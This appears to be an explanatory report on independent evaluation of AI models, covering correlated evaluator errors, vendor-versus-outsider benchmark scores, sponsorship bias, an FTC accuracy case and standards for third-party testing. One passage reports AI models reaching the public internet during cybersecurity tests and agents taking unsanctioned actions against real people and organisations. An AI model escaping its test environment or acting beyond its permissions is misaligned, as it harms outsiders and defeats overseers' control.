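| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 3.3 points | 4.1 points |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 2.9 points | 3.9 points |
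| Unlimited | 0 | 2.7 points | 3.9 points |

If evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging the results of five evaluators reduces error about as much as using one and a half independent ones would, because averaging only cancels the part of their errors that is unrelated. Adding fifteen more evaluators makes almost no difference.

Errors become correlated when evaluators share tasks, software or graders. If the support vendor's 200 tickets were too easy, five firms that all used them would all get scores that were too high, and a buyer might mistake their close agreement for confirmation. Five customers who each tested the assistant on their own tickets would probably disagree more, but the average of their scores would be a better guide to how it handles customers' tickets in general.

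The number of organisations named in a report can be misleading. An international network of ten governments has published three joint testing exercises. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Kenya's contribution broadened the test but did not provide a second measurement that could have exposed a fault in the first.

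Two evaluators using different tests give stronger evidence than one. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The security firm Irregular used other tasks, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's average success rate on one set of attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. On Irregular's hard challenges with real software and hardware, the rates were 39% for Astra and 17% for Sol. A flaw in the Zero Energy network can't explain both evaluators' results. However, AISI and Irregular have worked together on testing methods, so their errors may be partly related.

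### Do vendors overstate their scores?

Epoch AI made the most direct comparison between vendors' scores and an outsider's. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight companies and compared the company's published GPQA Diamond score with the score Epoch measured.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference in points | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
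| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. The table rules out large exaggerations on this benchmark, but the test would have missed a gap of less than about four to six points for any one model, because a difference had to exceed about two standard errors to count as significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that came from vendors, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. If vendors'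 scores were equally likely to fall on either side of Epoch's, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time.

That is weak evidence that vendors' scores tend to be slightly high. The difference could come from vendors choosing favourable settings, or from Epoch failing to find the best ones. Epoch treated its own score as the true value, so an error in its method would look like an error by the vendors. The sample also contains only one model per company and leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose published score on the same benchmark was ten points above Epoch's.

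Vendors and outside evaluators used the same GPQA Diamond questions, so their agreement mainly shows that vendors ran and marked the test much as an outsider would. It is very weak evidence about whether the questions measure scientific reasoning or had leaked into the training data. GPQA Diamond is also easy for outsiders to repeat, so a vendor that inflated its score on it would likely be caught.

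The *Evaluation Cards* study covers far more tests. In June 2026, its database held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. For 98.2% of its 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, the results came from only one party, often someone other than the model's developer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 95.5% of the 401 models had only third-party results.

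The tests would also be hard to repeat. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature or the limit on answer length. For 180 pairs with both a vendor's result and an outsider's, the vendors' entries contained none of these settings, and the outsiders' contained only 16.6% of them on average. The database is a community project, so a setting that a vendor published but nobody entered counts as missing.

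The study gives two very different figures for how often scores disagree. Both count a disagreement when scores differ by more than 5% of the scale, or five points on a 100-point test.

| Figure | What it is a share of | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | Pairs of model and benchmark that several parties reported | 65 of 900 |
| 51.9% | Groups of scores from several organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric | 94 of 181 |

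The two figures are compatible because one pair can have several metrics, such as accuracy on the first try and accuracy within five tries, so the 94 groups could easily belong to about 65 pairs. There are far fewer groups than pairs, so most of the 900 pairs apparently had no directly comparable scores. The 7.2% figure counts those pairs as if they agreed. The 51.9% figure is therefore a better measure of how often organisations disagree when they report the same thing.

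Neither figure shows who is right. The threshold does not account for chance. Two honest tests of the support assistant, each with its own 200 tickets, would differ by more than five points about 19% of the time. The software that matched entries from different sources also made mistakes. In a check of 200 names of each kind, it correctly matched 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. A wrong match can make sources appear to disagree when their scores come from different tests.

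One of the study's own examples may have a similar problem. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models. Even if they tested the same one, the gap would not be evidence about vendors' honesty, because neither organisation makes Llama.

### What funding and incentives do

Medicine has much more evidence on whether sponsors affect results. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results for a treatment's effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies, and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often.

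The review found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of the usual checks for bias, and sponsored studies did better on blinding. Companies may get more favourable results by comparing their treatment with a weak one, choosing a question on which they expect it to do well, or leaving disappointing studies unpublished. They may also mainly fund studies of treatments that already look promising, in which case part of the difference in results would reflect better treatments.

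The effect may differ in size for AI, where a test can take an afternoon and outsiders can often repeat it. But the pattern fits the evidence about AI vendors. On GPQA Diamond, where everyone uses the same questions, the vendors' figures were close to Epoch's. Vendors have more freedom to choose which tests to run and which results to mention.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, first released in November 2025, looked at what vendors report about topics such as bias, privacy and energy use. Its researchers scored each report from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Model developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party sources averaged 2.64. The comparison favours third parties because the researchers found many of the third-party sources by searching for papers on these topics. The scores measure how much detail a source gave, not whether its methods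 were sound.

The decline in reporting over time is harder to explain away. Meta reported its tests for bias in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although companies had already shown that they could do it. In one of ten interviews with developers' staff, an employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Outsiders can test a model for bias themselves, but they can't find out how much electricity its training used unless the vendor discloses it.

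Some vendors' figures are wrong for the use they advertise. Workado advertised 98% accuracy for a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. A coin toss would get about 50%. According to the FTC, Workado had said the tool drew on a wide range of material, such as blog posts, but its model was trained to classify only academic writing.

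Workado settled, and the FTC made its order final in August 2025. The order bars the company from advertising the accuracy of such tools without reliable evidence. One case can't show how common unsupported accuracy claims are, because regulators choose cases they expect to win.

### How outsiders get it wrong

Vendors can fairly reply that an outsider's lower score may be the outsider's fault. Outsiders lack the vendor's knowledge of the system's settings and often have less money, which makes it harder to draw out the system's full ability. AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and even how fast AI seems to be improving. A joint study by AISI and Irregular found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity. A non-profit that stops each attempt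 early to save money may therefore report a score that is too low.

Outside evaluators also make mistakes that raise scores. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 attempts, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error had given the model a head start. The network also had no security team defending it. AISI disclosed the error when it published the results in December 2026.

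Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence of a high success rate, with a 95% interval of about 76% to 100%, but only on a network with the head start. More runs with the same error would narrow the interval but would not show the success rate without the head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed every time, the comparison between the models is more reliable than the success rate itself.

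Independent evaluators can also lose control of their test environments. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during outside evaluators' cybersecurity tests, including tests by AISI, a government institute with no product to sell. OpenAI has an interest in stressing that others ran these tests, but AISI published its own report of an incident in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

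A vendor's test is still not as good as an outsider's. The two tend to err for different reasons, and a vendor has more to gain from leaving a flattering error in place. Their scores are most useful together if both publish enough detail for readers to work out why the scores differ. When OpenAI objected to its low score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, it could name the two settings responsible and ARC Prize could test them. If the support vendor reports 82% and an outside firm gets 70%, the average of 76% may not match any customer's experience. It would be better to find out whether the firm allowed fewer searches, marked more strictly or wrote harder tickets.

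### Duties and standards for outside evaluation

The European Union has the most detailed commitments. Its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives vendors a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that could pose "systemic risks", such as help with large cyberattacks or biological weapons, signatories promise to have the model tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

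Signatories to the code also promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access after release for research on these risks. Signatories may not train models on the evaluators' test material without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who test and publish responsibly. But a vendor still selects the evaluators, and the promises cover severe risks rather than the accuracy of commercial claims, so they would not require anyone to check the support vendor's 82% figure.

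In the United States, the duties are narrower. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but does not require them to use any. The rule most relevant to the support vendor, and the basis of the Workado case, is that a company needs evidence for what it advertises. The vendor's own test can count as evidence if it is good enough.

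NIST's guidance, including its AI 800-2 practices for benchmark tests, is voluntary. NIST has also outlined a broader standard for testing AI, but expects it to be a framework for choosing suitable methods rather than to prescribe particular ones. A vendor could follow such a framework and still choose an easy test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST's newer evaluation programme offers standardised, independent evaluations on blind data, which vendors have not seen. This takes the choice of tasks away from the vendor and makes the tasks harder to prepare for.

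Other guidance concerns the evaluators. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member government network, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* for third parties that assess models for governments and businesses. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's ISED asks evaluators to disclose as much as possible by default, so that others can judge the quality of a test and, where feasible, repeat it. The AEF-1 standard, as Adan and colleagues summarise it, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, including open-ended access to the model, enough time and computing power to explore it, and control over the methods and the presentation of results. The $20,000 test of the support assistant would not meet the last condition.

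Contracts can settle many of these points before anyone knows the result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that vendor and evaluator agree in advance on access to systems, information and staff, so that the vendor can't restrict access once the evaluator finds something worrying. It also suggests that evaluators disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, as financial auditors must. The vendor benefits too, because it can specify how the evaluator must protect the vendor's secrets.

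Vendors want to keep some discretion over outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, says third-party assessments can confirm safety claims, add independence and supply missing expertise, but recommends them "where appropriate". Discretion is reasonable because few outsiders are qualified to test for biological risks and every extra person with access to an unreleased model is a security risk. But discretion also lets a vendor decide that outside testing is inappropriate when it expects an unwelcome result.

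Payment is the hardest part to fix. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, because philanthropic money is unpredictable and too scarce. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses how to separate those who pay from those who evaluate, and treats collecting and distributing the money as distinct problems. With a common fund, no evaluator would lose its income by giving one company a bad result. But all the contributors would prefer lenient evaluators, so the fund would protect independence only if someone else decided who gets the money.
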